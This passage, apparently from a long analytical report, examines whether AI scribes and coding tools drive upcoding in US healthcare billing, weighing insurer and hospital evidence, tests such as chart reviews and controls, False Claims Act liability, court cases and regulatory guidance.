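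If these are relative changes, the shift is fairly small. For example, if 28 of every 100 visits had been level 3, 66 level 4 and four level 5, about five visits in 100 would have moved up, nearly all from level 3 to level 4.

The $1,004 combined higher billing per visit with an 18 percent increase in patients, according to a McLeod official quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *Rush, McLeod Health and FMOL Health report revenue gains from Suki AI*. The added patients would bring in much more revenue than moving five visits in 100 up one level, so most of the money probably came from them. The official said the $1,004 was the gain after paying for the subscription, and that the gain had since grown to $2,629.

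FMOL Health, another Suki customer, reported 6.5 percent more level 4 visits by returning patients, worth $862 per clinician per month, and 22 percent more patients. If the 6.5 percent is an increase in the number of level 4 visits and not in their share of visits, the increase in patients would more than explain it.

| | Compared with | Change in visits | Added revenue per clinician per month |
|---|---|---|---|
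| UCSF | Physicians without a scribe | +2.8% | about $254 |
| Five academic centers | Clinicians without a scribe | +0.49 a week | $167 |
| FMOL Health | Before the scribe | +22% | $862 |
| McLeod Health, pilot | Before the scribe | +18% | $1,004 after subscription cost |

The studies with a comparison group found much smaller gains than the customers' own reports. Part of the difference comes from prices, because the UCSF figure uses Medicare's rate and private insurers usually pay more. Customers who agree to be case studies are also likely to be satisfied, and a clinic that is already growing would see more patients even without a scribe. *An Evaluation of AI‐Generated Clinical Notes in the OpenNotes Era* analyzes what clinicians say about scribes. Several clinicians said the tools did not help them see more patients, but many valued them for coding support and for capturing the wording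 that payment rules require, including for HCCs.

Dai and colleagues cite two other health systems that reported more diagnoses. At Riverside Health in Virginia, documented HCC diagnoses per visit rose by 14 percent and physicians' billed work rose by 11 percent. In a study at Texas Oncology, diagnoses per visit rose from 3.0 to 4.1. These counts don't show whether the patients had the added conditions. TechTarget's *How AI scribes are shifting coding intensity, reimbursement* reports that insurers and market analysts have also found heavier coding in claims data, possibly linked to these tools.

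Most of this evidence concerns office visits, where billing one level higher adds tens of dollars. Healthcare Brew's *The benefits and hidden costs of AI scribes* reports that experts warn scribes could add more to costs in hospitals, which bill for much more expensive services.

### Nong and Neprash's argument, and the reply

In *Unintended Consequences of Using Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes for Billing* (JAMA Health Forum, 2026), Paige Nong and Hannah Neprash, health policy researchers at the University of Minnesota, argue that the way health systems buy and use scribes makes higher billing likely. They note that billing tools have become a standard part of scribes. Makers promise that fuller notes will lead to higher-intensity billing, and some advertise that their product maximizes the number and severity of recorded diagnoses. The organization that buys the scribe keeps much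 or all of the additional money, which comes from insurers and eventually from patients and taxpayers. The scribe may change nothing about a visit except that it is billed under a better-paid code.

The price of a scribe adds to the pressure. In NIHCM's *Exclusive Interview with the Researcher*, Neprash puts it at $300 to $500 per user per month. The average gain at UCSF, about $254 a month at Medicare's rate, would not cover that. Cigna told Trang that paying a visit one level lower saves it $50 on average. At $50 a visit, moving six to ten visits a month up one level would cover the scribe. Neprash also expects some organizations to recover the cost by asking doctors to see more patients.

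Neprash also warns about preventive visits, which insurance usually covers in full. If a patient mentions a sore shoulder at his yearly checkup and the scribe records it as a problem the doctor dealt with, the clinic may also bill for a problem visit, and the patient may not find out until the bill arrives. Ambience advertises software that detects "Modifier-25 opportunities". Modifier 25 is a code added to a claim that lets a clinician charge for a separate visit on the same day as another service. The extra charge is legitimate if the doctor did significant extra work on the shoulder, and the note is the main evidence of that work.

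LaPointe (2026) reports in *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree* that the makers say their tools correct years of under-documentation and blame the billing system. Suki, which says its tools can bring in $1,688 more per user per month, declined to comment to Trang on insurers' claim that the tools are partly responsible for rising costs. Ambience emphasizes compliance, pointing to reminders of the rules while the doctor writes and outside audits of its coding. The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls the claims about coding intensity "unsubstantiated" and says they ignore other causes, such as an aging population.

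Aging is a poor explanation for the UCSF result, because physicians with and without scribes there were treating patients over the same weeks, though it could explain a slow national rise in coding. Under-documentation is a stronger explanation. Clinicians do leave out many codes, and Dai and colleagues accept that higher billing often reflects details that were previously missing. But a tool that only made notes more accurate should also lower some codes, for example by showing that a doctor had billed level 4 for a visit with one simple problem. The figures from McLeod and FMOL are net changes, so they do not show how many visits moved down, which a tool's maker could easily count.

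Even accurate coding can raise spending without improving care, as it does in Medicare Advantage. Daniel Polsky, a Johns Hopkins University health economist who co-wrote the policy brief, told Trang that insurers should lower their rates if bills rise while care stays the same. Clinics that use AI scribes would then earn about what they did before, minus the cost of the software. Clinics without them would be paid the lower rates for the same codes as before, and Polsky expects many of these to be small practices in poor areas.

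DuPre disagrees that the care stays the same. After one of his first visits with a scribe, a woman he had treated for about 15 years told him he had never been so engaged. He now summarizes each visit aloud for the patient and the software, and patients then raise problems they had not mentioned. If the doctor deals with those problems, the longer list of diagnoses reflects more care. The University of Minnesota is leading a nationwide study of how spending changes after clinics adopt scribes. Neprash wants such research to determine how much of any increase comes from valuable care and how much from upcoding.

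## Telling better coding from overcoding

When higher-weighted codes become more common after a hospital or clinic installs a suggestion tool, the tool may be prompting physicians to record real diagnoses they used to leave out. It may also be leading them to record diagnoses and visit levels that the patients' condition and care don't support. Payments rise in both cases, and a claim looks the same whether its codes are right or wrong. Many tools probably do both, so researchers need to know how many of the added codes are false.

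Customers of these tools tend to report added revenue, and researchers often report acceptance rates, but neither figure distinguishes better coding from overcoding. In an invented example, two clinics use the same tool, which makes 800 right suggestions and 200 wrong ones at each. Doctors at the careful clinic usually check the chart before they answer, and they accept 60 percent of the right suggestions and 30 percent of the wrong ones. Doctors at the careless clinic answer according to how busy they are, and they accept 54 percent of both kinds. Each clinic accepts 540 suggestions, but 60 of those are wrong at the careful clinic and 108 at the careless one.

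| Invented example | Careful clinic | Careless clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Right suggestions accepted | 480 of 800 | 432 of 800 |
| Wrong suggestions accepted | 60 of 200 | 108 of 200 |
| Acceptance rate | 54% | 54% |
| False share of the added codes | 11% | 20% |

If each code brought in $1,000, both clinics would report $540,000 in new revenue and the same acceptance rate. Nobody could tell them apart without knowing which suggestions were right. The acceptance rate is also a poor guide to whether a tool is improving, because it goes up when the suggestions get better, when the maker ticks the boxes in advance, or when doctors stop reading the suggestions.

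### Tests that can separate the two

The most direct test is a blinded chart review. Experts read a random sample of records and decide which diagnoses and visit level each one supports, without knowing what the tool suggested or what the clinic billed. The sample must include visits where the tool suggested nothing, because a review that starts from billed codes misses omissions. If the experts also review visits by clinicians without the tool, they can count how many omissions it corrected for each false code it added. In the invented example, the careful clinic gained eight correct codes for every wrong one, and the careless clinic gained four.

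Such reviews are expensive, and experts often disagree about the right code, as the raters in Tasmania did. Reviewers also need evidence that did not come from the tool. Laboratory results, vital signs and any recording of the visit are better evidence than a note drafted by an AI scribe.

Insurers have claims for every patient but charts for few, so they often check whether treatment follows the diagnosis. The Wall Street Journal used this test and found that few patients whose HIV diagnosis came only from their insurer took HIV drugs. The test works well for diseases that nearly always need treatment, but it is easy to misread. If doctors were already treating a condition but not coding it, correcting the omission adds codes without changing the amount of treatment. Unchanged treatment is therefore evidence that patients did not become sicker, but it can't distinguish corrected omissions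 from false codes. To tell them apart, a researcher has to check whether doctors treated the patients who received the extra codes for that condition.

Codes that bring in no money can serve as a control. A tool that makes records more complete should add the 80-year-old man's hearing loss as readily as his respiratory failure, although only the respiratory failure changes the payment for his stay. At the Munich eye hospital, recorded diagnoses rose a great deal after a software change, even though the hospital received no payment for them. CMS also created a natural test when it dropped many diagnoses from the Medicare Advantage payment model. If a tool stopped suggesting those diagnoses as soon as they no longer brought in money, its purpose was not to complete the record.

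Two Norwegian studies of hospital payment compared pairs of payment groups, one for complicated stays and one for uncomplicated stays of the same kind. *Economic incentives and diagnostic coding in a public health care system* found that hospitals classified more stays as complicated in the pairs where doing so paid more. The share coded as complicated was 14 percentage points higher when the payment difference was one full DRG point, but the average difference was only 0.28 points, which corresponds to about four percentage points. Coding did not change in step with year-to-year changes in the payment difference. *Predicting diagnostic coding in hospitals* compared pairs where complicated coding raised payment with a control group where it did not. The payment incentive had only a very small effect after adjustment for the patients' characteristics, and none in the last five years of the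 data. A simple comparison of well-paid and badly paid codes would probably have overstated the effect of payment.

The control shows whether a tool favors paid codes, but not whether the codes are correct, because a tool that adds paid and unpaid codes equally might add both incorrectly.

Coding also changes for reasons unrelated to software, so any before-and-after figure needs a comparison with hospitals or clinicians who did not adopt the tool in the same period, as in the UCSF study of AI scribes. The two groups may still differ in other ways. For example, *Trends in High-Severity Billing of Hospitalized Medicare Beneficiaries* found that hospitalists, physicians who work only in hospitals, billed at higher levels than other general physicians, that the gap was growing, and that differences between their patients did not seem to explain it. A hospital that bought an AI tool and hired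 more hospitalists in the same year could easily mistake the effect of the hiring for an effect of the software.

Finally, the tool's maker can count how often the tool suggests removing a code or choosing a lower one, since an accurate tool should sometimes do both. Additions may still outnumber removals, because clinicians may omit diagnoses more often than they invent them. But a tool that never suggests a removal or a lower code can correct only undercoding. This is the easiest of the tests because it needs only the software's own logs, though a maker could pass it by suggesting the removal of codes that don't affect payment.

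### Six health systems that announced AI scribes

Insurers and hospitals argue most about claims studies that use few of these tests. Trilliant Health, a health care analytics company, followed office visits at six large health systems from 2018 to 2024. Its *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination* reports that visits billed at level 4 or 5 became more common at all six. Their share of returning patients' visits rose by 7 to 12 percentage points, and their share of new patients' visits rose by more, from 60.5 to 80 percent at one system.

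Trilliant chose the six systems because they had publicly announced that they were adopting AI scribes. It therefore knew that each system had the software at some point, but not which doctors used it or at which visits. Allison Oakes, its chief research officer, acknowledged in Healthcare Innovation's *What's the Link Between Ambient Scribes and Increased Coding Intensity?* that the systems started at different times. Trilliant could have used those dates as a good test, because coding should have jumped at each system soon after its own start if scribes were the cause, but it did not run that comparison.

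Scribes were also not yet common for most of the six years. Trilliant dates their rapid adoption to the last 24 months. The rules for choosing a visit level changed in 2021, halfway through the period, and Trilliant notes the timing but cannot separate the effect of the rules from that of the software.

The study has no comparison group, but an earlier Trilliant analysis provides a rough one. Nationally, the share of returning patients' visits to physicians' offices billed at level 4 alone rose from 38.5 to 45 percent between 2018 and 2023. That 6.5-point rise is close to the increase for levels 4 and 5 together at the slower-growing of the six systems over a slightly longer period, so much of the shift would probably have happened without scribes.

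A breakdown by diagnosis covers only 2021 to 2024, so it avoids the change of rules, though doctors may still have been getting used to the new ones. High-level visits by returning patients became more common in every category of diagnosis. The largest increase, from 46.6 to 62.9 percent, was in the ICD-10 chapter for checkups, screening and other contacts that are not illnesses. That chapter also includes follow-up of serious diseases, so the increase does not prove overcoding, but a chart review could sensibly start there.

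Trilliant thinks the increase mostly corrects earlier undercoding. It argues that scribes follow rules more consistently than people do, and that fraud on this scale would need a conspiracy among software makers or among doctors at unrelated health systems. The conspiracy argument is fairly good against deliberate fraud but does not rule out overcoding, because a scribe that lists every complaint a patient mentions would raise visit levels at unrelated systems without anyone intending it. Oakes was more cautious in the interview, saying there was no hard evidence either way and calling the undercoding explanation a hunch. Trilliant's main customers are hospitals and health systems, which is a reason to want stronger evidence.

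She also pointed out that the treatment and the conversation stay the same when a visit that used to cost $100 is billed at $130. Trilliant proposes audits as a remedy, since scribes create a digital record of each visit. Audits would work only where the health system has kept the recording or transcript.

### Anemia after childbirth

Blue Cross and Blue Shield, a federation of insurers, covers about one in three Americans. Its national association, BCBSA, has published two analyses of hospital claims. *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* (Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues, 2026) used claims from April 2022 to March 2025 for patients with commercial insurance. It examined payment groups with more than one severity tier and counted a stay as complex if it fell into a higher tier.

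In the tenth of hospitals with the fastest growth, the share of complex stays rose from 46.8 to 59.8 percent. At the other hospitals it rose from 51.2 to 55.4 percent. Sorting hospitals by growth guarantees a gap in growth between the top tenth and the rest, so the gap alone doesn't show that anything new happened at the fast-growing hospitals. They also started below the others and did not overtake them until the end of 2023, so part of their growth may have been catching up.

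Wennberg and colleagues then examined a single diagnosis, acute anemia from blood loss, in women who had just given birth. They compared it with blood transfusions, which are easy to find in claims.

| Share of maternity stays | Hospitals where the anemia code grew fastest | Other hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Anemia code, spring 2022 | 4.0% | 7.9% |
| Anemia code, early 2025 | 12.3% | 8.2% |
| Transfusion, spring 2022 | 0.8% | 1.1% |
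| Transfusion, early 2025 | 1.2% | 1.1% |

Transfusions barely changed while the code tripled, so the women were probably not losing much more blood. But hospitals that had failed to code milder anemia would show the same pattern once they began to code it. Transfusion is also a narrow measure of treatment. RACmonitor's *Insight into a Payer's Perspective*, a commentary for hospital billing staff, objects that the coding guidelines accept a secondary diagnosis that staff evaluated or monitored, even if they did not treat it. It adds that documentation specialists often record this anemia when they review maternity cases, especially after cesarean births. Not every hospital has them review these cases, and one that started could see a sudden rise in the code without any AI.

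The other hospitals offer a rough guide to how much of the increase was corrected undercoding. They recorded a little over seven anemia codes for every transfusion throughout the period, while the fast-growing hospitals went from five to ten. At the other hospitals' ratio, the fast-growing hospitals would have coded anemia in about 8 or 9 percent of maternity stays in early 2025, instead of 12.3 percent. Nobody has checked whether the other hospitals code correctly, but if they do, around half of the increase could be corrected undercoding.

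The only chart review in these studies suggests a worse problem at one hospital system, among the largest outliers in the country. The share of its maternity admissions coded for anemia rose from 2.9 to 23.5 percent between 2022 and 2024. A Blue Cross plan audited the system's anemia cases with an obstetrician's help and found that fewer than 20 percent met clinical criteria for anemia. If the audited cases were typical, fewer than 5 in 100 mothers there had the condition and about 19 in 100 had an unsupported code, which would be overcoding on a large scale. But the plan used its own physician, did not describe the audit as blinded, and reported neither the number of charts nor the criteria. The treating physicians may also have used a looser definition of anemia than the plan did.

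The audit gives no information on whether that system used AI. Wennberg and colleagues inferred the role of AI throughout, from surveys of hospitals and from press releases by software makers and their customers. In one survey of 43 nonprofit hospital organizations in the fall of 2024, 60 percent were testing or using software that listens to visits, and 45 percent software that codes on its own. This evidence was not linked to coding at particular hospitals. The timing does not fit closely either. Wennberg and colleagues treat 2022 and 2023 as the baseline before significant adoption, but 54.2 percent of stays at the fast-growing hospitals were already complex by the last quarter of 2023, so more than half of the increase there came before the tools were supposed to have had much effect.

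The cost estimate has a similar weakness, because it attributes any change in the mix of complex and simple stays to coding, even if the patients changed. Wennberg and colleagues compared spending in 2024 and 2025 with what the insurers would have paid if the mix had stayed at its earlier level. They estimate that heavier coding accounted for about a fifth of a 9 percent rise in inpatient costs per member from 2023 to 2024.

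In a press release, BCBSA extended the analysis to the whole country and estimated that roughly $2.3 billion in spending, more than two-thirds of it for outpatient care, "may be tied to" AI-enabled coding. HFMA (2026) dropped the qualification and reported that AI-enabled coding "drove" the spending, although it also quoted an expert on the hospitals' side who attributed the increase to more accurate documentation.

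### The $942 million estimate

BCBSA's second analysis, published in September 2026, covers 2023 to 2025 and a wider range of hospital stays. The share of stays billed as medically complex rose from 37 to 40 percent, according to Common Dreams' *AI Battle Between Insurers and Hospitals Jacked Up Patient Prices*, and BCBSA put the added cost to its plans at $942 million. Of that, $653 million, an average of about $11,800 per case, came from secondary diagnoses that moved more than 55,000 additional cases into a complex category. Hospitals receive that money, and Digital Trends notes that some patients may also pay more because coinsurance is a percentage of the bill.

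At the hospitals with the fastest coding growth, more bowel operations counted as complex, but intensive care, transfusions, repeat operations and length of stay were similar or lower. Together, these measures are better evidence than transfusions alone, because patients with serious complications would normally need more of at least one of them. However, improvements in surgery could hide a small increase in illness, since patients might recover faster than equally sick patients did a few years earlier.

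Luke Chalker, a co-author of the analysis, concluded that AI is "identifying more billable conditions, not sicker patients". A hospital could agree and reply that the conditions were real and its coders used to miss them. Both sides would expect care to stay the same, so only a review of patients' charts can settle the dispute.

Muoio (2026), in *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more*, quotes Razia Hashmi, BCBSA's vice president of clinical affairs, as asking why one of two similar hospitals with similar patients would diverge from the other. Hashmi allowed for some correct coding but thought "technology-enabled upcoding" more likely. One possible answer is that the two hospitals had different habits to begin with, as the hospitals in the March analysis did.

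The September analysis also grouped hospitals by how fast their coding grew. News accounts connect the growth to AI because more hospitals were using the tools during those years, but none describes a comparison between hospitals with and without the software. The wording "Use of AI coding tools cost" is therefore stronger than the evidence supports. The analysis does establish fairly well that coding became heavier while treatment did not.

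### The hospitals' reply

The American Hospital Association argues that hospital patients really are sicker. The population is aging, chronic illness is more common, and routine care has moved to outpatient clinics, which leaves the harder cases in the hospital. The association cites an analysis in which the case-mix index rose about 5 percent between 2019 and 2024. But the index also rises when hospitals code the same patients more heavily, so the increase alone doesn't show whether patients are sicker.

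The move to outpatient care is the best of these explanations for a sudden change. If a hospital starts sending its healthiest hip replacement patients home the same day, the share of complex stays jumps without any change in coding. Aging is too slow to explain a rise of 13 points in less than three years, and most commercially insured patients are under 65. Neither explanation works well for maternity stays, because nearly all American births take place in hospitals and healthy mothers have not moved elsewhere. That makes the anemia figures more useful than the overall trend in complex stays.

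The association also says that AI makes coding more accurate, that clinicians remain legally responsible for it, and that changes in coding guidelines have shifted the numbers. The last point matters for the Trilliant study, which spans one of those changes. The other two are arguments that overcoding shouldn't happen, and they don't show how often it does.

The association's most pointed argument is that insurers save money whenever they can treat a higher code as inflated. It complains that some now reduce payments automatically without reading the records, and that many of the same companies describe their members as sicker when that raises the payments the insurers receive. The Medicare Advantage cases in earlier years support the charge of inconsistency. This inconsistency doesn't make the Blue Cross figures wrong, but it is a reason to want someone other than an insurer or a hospital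 to choose and read the charts.

### The rise before AI

Coded severity was rising well before hospitals had these tools. HHS OIG's *Trend Toward More Expensive Inpatient Hospital Stays in Medicare Emerged Before COVID-19* reports that the number of Medicare stays billed at the highest severity level rose by almost 20 percent between fiscal years 2014 and 2019, while the number at every other level fell. By 2019 the highest-severity stays accounted for nearly half of Medicare's spending on inpatient care.

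Two details suggest that some of the increase was overcoding. Stays at the highest level became shorter on average, and nearly a third of them were particularly short. Over half qualified for the highest level because of a single diagnosis, so one doubtful code could have decided the payment. The inspector general recommended that CMS review the hospitals that billed such stays most often. CMS did not agree to this, but accepted that more work was needed to establish how much of the change was upcoding. According to HFMA (2021), the American Hospital Association objected then, as it does now, that the figures ignored the growing complexity of care.

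Other data show the same trend. *Massachusetts hospitals increasingly coding at the highest severity level*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the share of the state's admissions at the highest of four severity levels, excluding Covid cases, rose from 4.4 percent in 2013 to 9.1 percent in 2020. *Trends in Diagnosis Related Groups for Inpatient Admissions* found a shift toward stays with a major complication between 2012 and 2016 in most of the 20 best-paid families of payment groups. This shift was worth at least $1.2 billion, but patients' other illnesses did not increase consistently. The shift was largest for heart failure, chronic lung disease and pneumonia, three conditions for which Medicare also penalized hospitals with too many readmissions. Hospitals therefore had a reason besides payment for the stay to document those patients more fully, and they were installing electronic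 records in the same years.

In *Upcoding Linked To Up To Two-Thirds Of Growth In Highest-Intensity Hospital Discharges*, Crespin, Dworsky and colleagues (2024) tried to estimate how much of the growth in top-severity hospital stays came from coding. Using nearly 38 million stays in five states from 2011 to 2019, they worked out how a patient's age, health on admission, length of stay and hospital predicted a top-severity code in an early year, then applied the same formula to later patients. The number of top-severity stays, adjusted for population, rose by 41 percent, while the formula predicted a rise of 13 percent. The unexplained two-thirds of the growth corresponded to $14.6 billion in payments in 2019.

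The code from the 80-year-old man's query, acute respiratory failure with low oxygen, is one of those behind the increase. It appeared in 9 percent of simple pneumonia stays in 2016 and 16.7 percent in 2019. Pneumonia is unlikely to have become that much more dangerous in three years. The claims data don't show whether physicians were failing to name the condition in 2016 or naming it too readily by 2019.

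Whaley and his co-authors use "upcoding" for any systematic move to higher severity, accurate or not, which is broader than the usual meaning. They call their estimate an upper bound because they had no charts and could not adjust for everything that makes a patient sicker. But the estimate could also be too low. The measure of health on admission is built from diagnosis codes, so heavier coding may have made patients look sicker and hidden part of the change.

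They also think accurate coding can lead insurers to overpay. If hospitals start to code milder complications, the patients in the top payment group become cheaper to treat on average, but insurers keep paying the price set for the old, sicker group until someone revises it.

Any effect of AI has to be measured against the earlier trend. Among privately insured patients, Crespin and colleagues attribute to changed coding an extra 5.5 percent of stays at the top severity level by 2019, or about 0.7 points a year. BCBSA's complex share rose by three points in three years, or one point a year, with no adjustment for patients' health. The comparison is loose because BCBSA's complex category appears to include more than the top level, but it gives little sign that the shift to higher codes sped up sharply across all hospitals when AI arrived. The fastest-growing tenth of hospitals did change quickly.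 BCBSA could check whether that was new by measuring the change in the tenth that grew fastest over three years in the 2010s.

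## Who answers for an accepted suggestion

The clinician who accepts a wrong code and the organization that bills for it have to answer for it, even if software proposed it. For government programs, the main law is the False Claims Act, which applies to anyone who knowingly submits a false claim or causes someone else to submit one. The Act makes no exception for a code that came from a pick list, a clarification query or an AI tool.

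The rule makes sense because the physician has seen the patient and can decline a suggestion, while the organization chose the tool and receives the money. But checking suggestions takes time. Millstein, the internist, faced an alert with eight diagnoses when his appointment had already run over. If a doctor needed two minutes to find the evidence for each diagnosis, checking eight would take 16 minutes, and doing so at 20 visits would take more than five hours. A doctor's acceptance may therefore mean little more than that the doctor saw the list.

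A physician can quickly answer some questions about a suggested code, such as whether she dealt with the patient's heart failure that day. She can't easily find out whether the tool looks only for diagnoses that raise payment, or how often the suggestions her colleagues accepted were wrong. Her employer can find out both by checking the software's logs and a sample of charts, so it makes little sense to treat her approval as the only safeguard.

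### What the False Claims Act covers

Under the U.S. Code's *False claims* section, a person acts knowingly if she knows that the information is false, deliberately avoids finding out, or recklessly disregards whether it is true. The government does not have to prove intent to defraud. The false information must also be capable of influencing payment, which on a hospital claim is usually true of acute respiratory failure but not of hearing loss.

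The Act also covers some requests for money that go to a government contractor. A medical group that sends false diagnoses to a Medicare Advantage plan can therefore be liable even if it never bills Medicare itself.

A violator owes three times the government's loss plus a penalty of $5,000 to $10,000 per violation, which the government adjusts for inflation. A hospital that knowingly billed 100 stays with a false diagnosis that added $2,900 to each would have received $290,000 too much. It would owe $870,000 plus at least $500,000 in penalties. Private citizens, such as a hospital's own coders, can sue on the government's behalf.

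An honest mistake can later become a violation of the False Claims Act, which also applies to anyone who knowingly and improperly avoids repaying an overpayment. If a hospital unknowingly bills a tool's wrong code in March and an internal audit finds the error in September, the hospital can't keep the money. A court may reduce the triple damages to double if the violator reports what it knows within 30 days and cooperates fully, provided that no legal action has begun and the violator knew of no investigation.

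In Medicare Advantage, the plan owes the repayment because it received the money. Frier Levitt, a law firm that advises physician groups, recommends that groups and software vendors that find an unsupported code tell the plan in time for it to correct the record.

### When unchecked codes become reckless

No court seems to have decided whether a hospital acts recklessly if it bills an AI tool's codes without anyone reading them. The answer would probably depend on what the hospital did before it relied on the tool and what it learned afterwards.

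Suppose a hospital has professional coders check the tool on several hundred charts, finds few errors and keeps checking a sample every month. Some wrong codes will still reach Medicare, but these are mistakes, and the hospital has a good argument that it took care to find them.

Suppose a hospital's coders complain that the tool adds acute respiratory failure for nearly every patient who received oxygen. The hospital pulls 100 of these charts and finds that 40 don't support the diagnosis. It now knows that many of its next 100 such claims will be wrong, though not which ones. If it keeps billing them without reviewing the charts, the argument for reckless disregard is strong. It also has reason to look for overpayments on earlier claims.

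A hospital can't protect itself by refusing to sample charts, since deliberate ignorance also counts as knowledge. The case is harder if the hospital sincerely trusted the maker's accuracy figure. The GAO found few independent evaluations of these tools, and an overall figure can hide errors in the codes that affect payment. A tool that gets 500 of 10,000 codes wrong is 95 percent accurate, but if 300 of those errors are among the 1,000 codes that raise payment, 30 percent of the codes that raise payment are wrong. A court would probably ask whether the hospital had warnings, such as complaints from physicians or a sudden jump in one diagnosis.

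Individual physicians can also be liable. A California medical group, its management company, a radiology group and one physician agreed to settlements totaling $62.85 million over allegedly unsupported codes for spinal conditions, according to Frier Levitt.

### A case over queries that succeeded

In March 2012 Good Samaritan Hospital agreed to pay $793,548 over malnutrition diagnoses. The Justice Department said in its announcement, quoted in Integra Med Analytics' *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2020), that employees used "leading questions" to get physicians to answer that a patient was malnourished. The Kaiser case also settled, for far more money, and neither case produced a ruling on how far a query may go in suggesting a diagnosis.

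### The Baylor case

Integra's own lawsuit failed. The company analyzed Medicare claims and sued Baylor Scott & White Health, which runs about 20 hospitals in Texas, alleging $61.8 million in false claims. The government declined to join. Integra objected to Baylor's training, its tip sheets for doctors and its queries, which mostly offered diagnoses that would raise payment. It focused on three major complications: encephalopathy, respiratory failure and severe malnutrition.

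For patients admitted with one group of heart valve disorders, Baylor coded encephalopathy in 7.04 percent of claims and other hospitals in 2.67 percent. Each such code brought Baylor nearly $13,000, according to Integra. Doctors who worked both at Baylor and elsewhere were nearly twice as likely to record one of the three complications at Baylor. That comparison is good evidence that something at Baylor changed what they recorded, although their patients there may have differed. It can't show whether Baylor's codes were wrong or the other hospitals' codes were incomplete.

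The trial judge dismissed the suit in August 2019. In the *Order Granting Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas, 2019), he reasoned that a plan to record more complications is not in itself a plan to submit false claims. He relied on a 2007 CMS statement that it saw nothing wrong with hospitals "taking full advantage of coding opportunities" that the medical record supports. Integra had to allege that Baylor knew a code was incorrect, and in his view Integra had not done so.

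The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, upheld the dismissal in May 2020. Other hospitals had recorded the three complications more often every year and were approaching Baylor's rates, so the judges reasoned that Baylor might simply have been ahead of them in following Medicare's new payment rules. They concluded that Baylor's query forms were not leading, because the forms offered many options, a box for declining and a notice telling physicians not to read anything into the question. Integra had also listed individual patients and their diagnoses without explaining what made each diagnosis false. A former coder had described pressure to code unethically, but not what anyone had told her to do.

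The judges' point about other hospitals is weaker than it looks, because those hospitals' rates would also have approached Baylor's if they had been learning to overcode. Severe malnutrition was one of the three complications, and the inspector general later found large overpayments for it at hospitals across the country. But the judges had to decide only whether Integra's complaint was detailed enough to proceed, not whether Baylor's codes were right, and they did not address the question of knowledge. The unpublished opinion binds later courts only in limited circumstances. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in December 2020, according to the law firm King & Spalding.

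Integra argued in its petition that another appeals court had let a case built on weaker statistics proceed, so a similar suit might survive elsewhere, but a plaintiff would do better with charts that contradict the codes. The government's complaint against Kaiser quoted internal messages and audits, while Integra had mostly billing data. An AI tool that logs every suggestion and answer would make the wording of queries much easier to prove. The log would help less against a hospital whose queries looked as balanced as Baylor's, unless someone also compared the answers with the charts.

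### The makers of the software

A software company that never bills Medicare can still be liable for causing someone else's false claim. The closest example is DxID, a coding company affiliated with the insurer Independent Health. The government alleged that DxID searched old charts and sent queries to physicians to add diagnoses the records did not support. In December 2024 Independent Health agreed to pay up to $98 million, according to PCG Software's *False Diagnosis Fraud, Waste, and Abuse Library*.

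The best-known case about a software prompt concerned prescriptions. Practice Fusion, an electronic health records vendor, asked an opioid company for nearly $1 million to create an alert that would lead doctors to prescribe more extended-release opioids. The Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million* (2020) reports that Practice Fusion signed a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors file charges but hold off on pursuing them if the company meets certain conditions. Covington (2020), a law firm, calls the case the department's first criminal action against a maker of electronic health records.

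Practice Fusion's offense was taking a kickback, so the case doesn't establish that a software maker is liable for a badly designed coding prompt. A coding tool usually earns money for the hospital that buys it, with no outside company paying to influence the advice. The case would be a closer precedent if a drug company paid a maker to suggest the diagnosis that justifies its drug. A doctor who saw that suggestion couldn't tell that someone had paid for it.

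Without a kickback, a plaintiff would have to prove that the maker knew its tool was producing false claims. Advertising higher revenue is probably not enough. The trial judge in the Baylor case cited an earlier ruling that a company may encourage hospitals to pursue legitimate profits. The maker's own data could be stronger evidence. If charts from several customers showed that a suggestion was usually wrong, and the maker kept sending it to hospitals where physicians accepted nearly everything, it would be hard to argue that the resulting false claims were accidental.

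### Official guidance on AI prompts

The health department's inspector general published compliance guidance for Medicare Advantage on February 3, 2026, the first specific to the program since 1999. It lists practices the office considers potentially abusive, including queries and AI-generated prompts that lead physicians to add diagnoses the patient did not have. The list also covers diagnoses that did not affect the patient's care, so a prompt can be a problem even if the diagnosis is true, as with aortic atherosclerosis at Kaiser.

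The list also includes failing to delete old codes after a chart review has found them unsupported. A company does this when it searches charts for missing diagnoses but ignores the incorrect diagnoses it finds.

HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Industry Segment-Specific Compliance Program Guidance* is voluntary, and the law firm Parker Poe (2026) notes that the inspector general does not prohibit AI in coding. But the guidance could still matter in court. Frier Levitt argues that an organization that continues a practice after the inspector general has publicly called it abusive will find it harder to deny acting knowingly or recklessly. The firm advises clients to keep records of which AI suggestions their staff reviewed, accepted and rejected. Such records would help a careful organization, but they would hurt one whose staff accepted everything within seconds.

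CMS has proposed to stop paying for some diagnoses regardless of intent. For 2027, it proposed excluding diagnoses from chart reviews that are not linked to a particular visit, except for members who change plans. Insurers would then have less to gain from running software over old records.

### Audits of Medicare Advantage diagnoses

In its RADV audits, CMS samples a plan's members and asks for medical records that support their HCCs. In January 2026 the official in charge acknowledged in *Update on the Status of Medicare Advantage Risk Adjustment Data Validation Audits* that the audits were several years behind (Ferraina, 2026). The last significant recovery was for 2007 payments. Audits for 2011 to 2013 found overpayments of 5 to 8 percent, and the federal government estimates that overpayments now total about $17 billion a year.

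CMS now plans to audit every eligible contract, with samples of 35 to 200 members. The amount it can recover depends largely on whether it may project the errors in a sample onto the whole contract, as a 2023 rule would have allowed. Suppose CMS samples 200 members of a plan with 50,000 and finds an average overpayment of $400. The plan would owe $80,000 without projection and $20 million with it. An insurer that expects to repay only the errors in a small sample has little financial reason to check its prompts.

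A federal judge in Texas struck down parts of the rule in September 2025, and the government appealed. When the Fifth Circuit heard the case on October 5, 2026, the judges seemed to doubt that CMS had followed the proper steps in making the rule, according to Brewer (2026), *5th Circ. Hints CMS Medicare Advantage Rule May Violate APA*.

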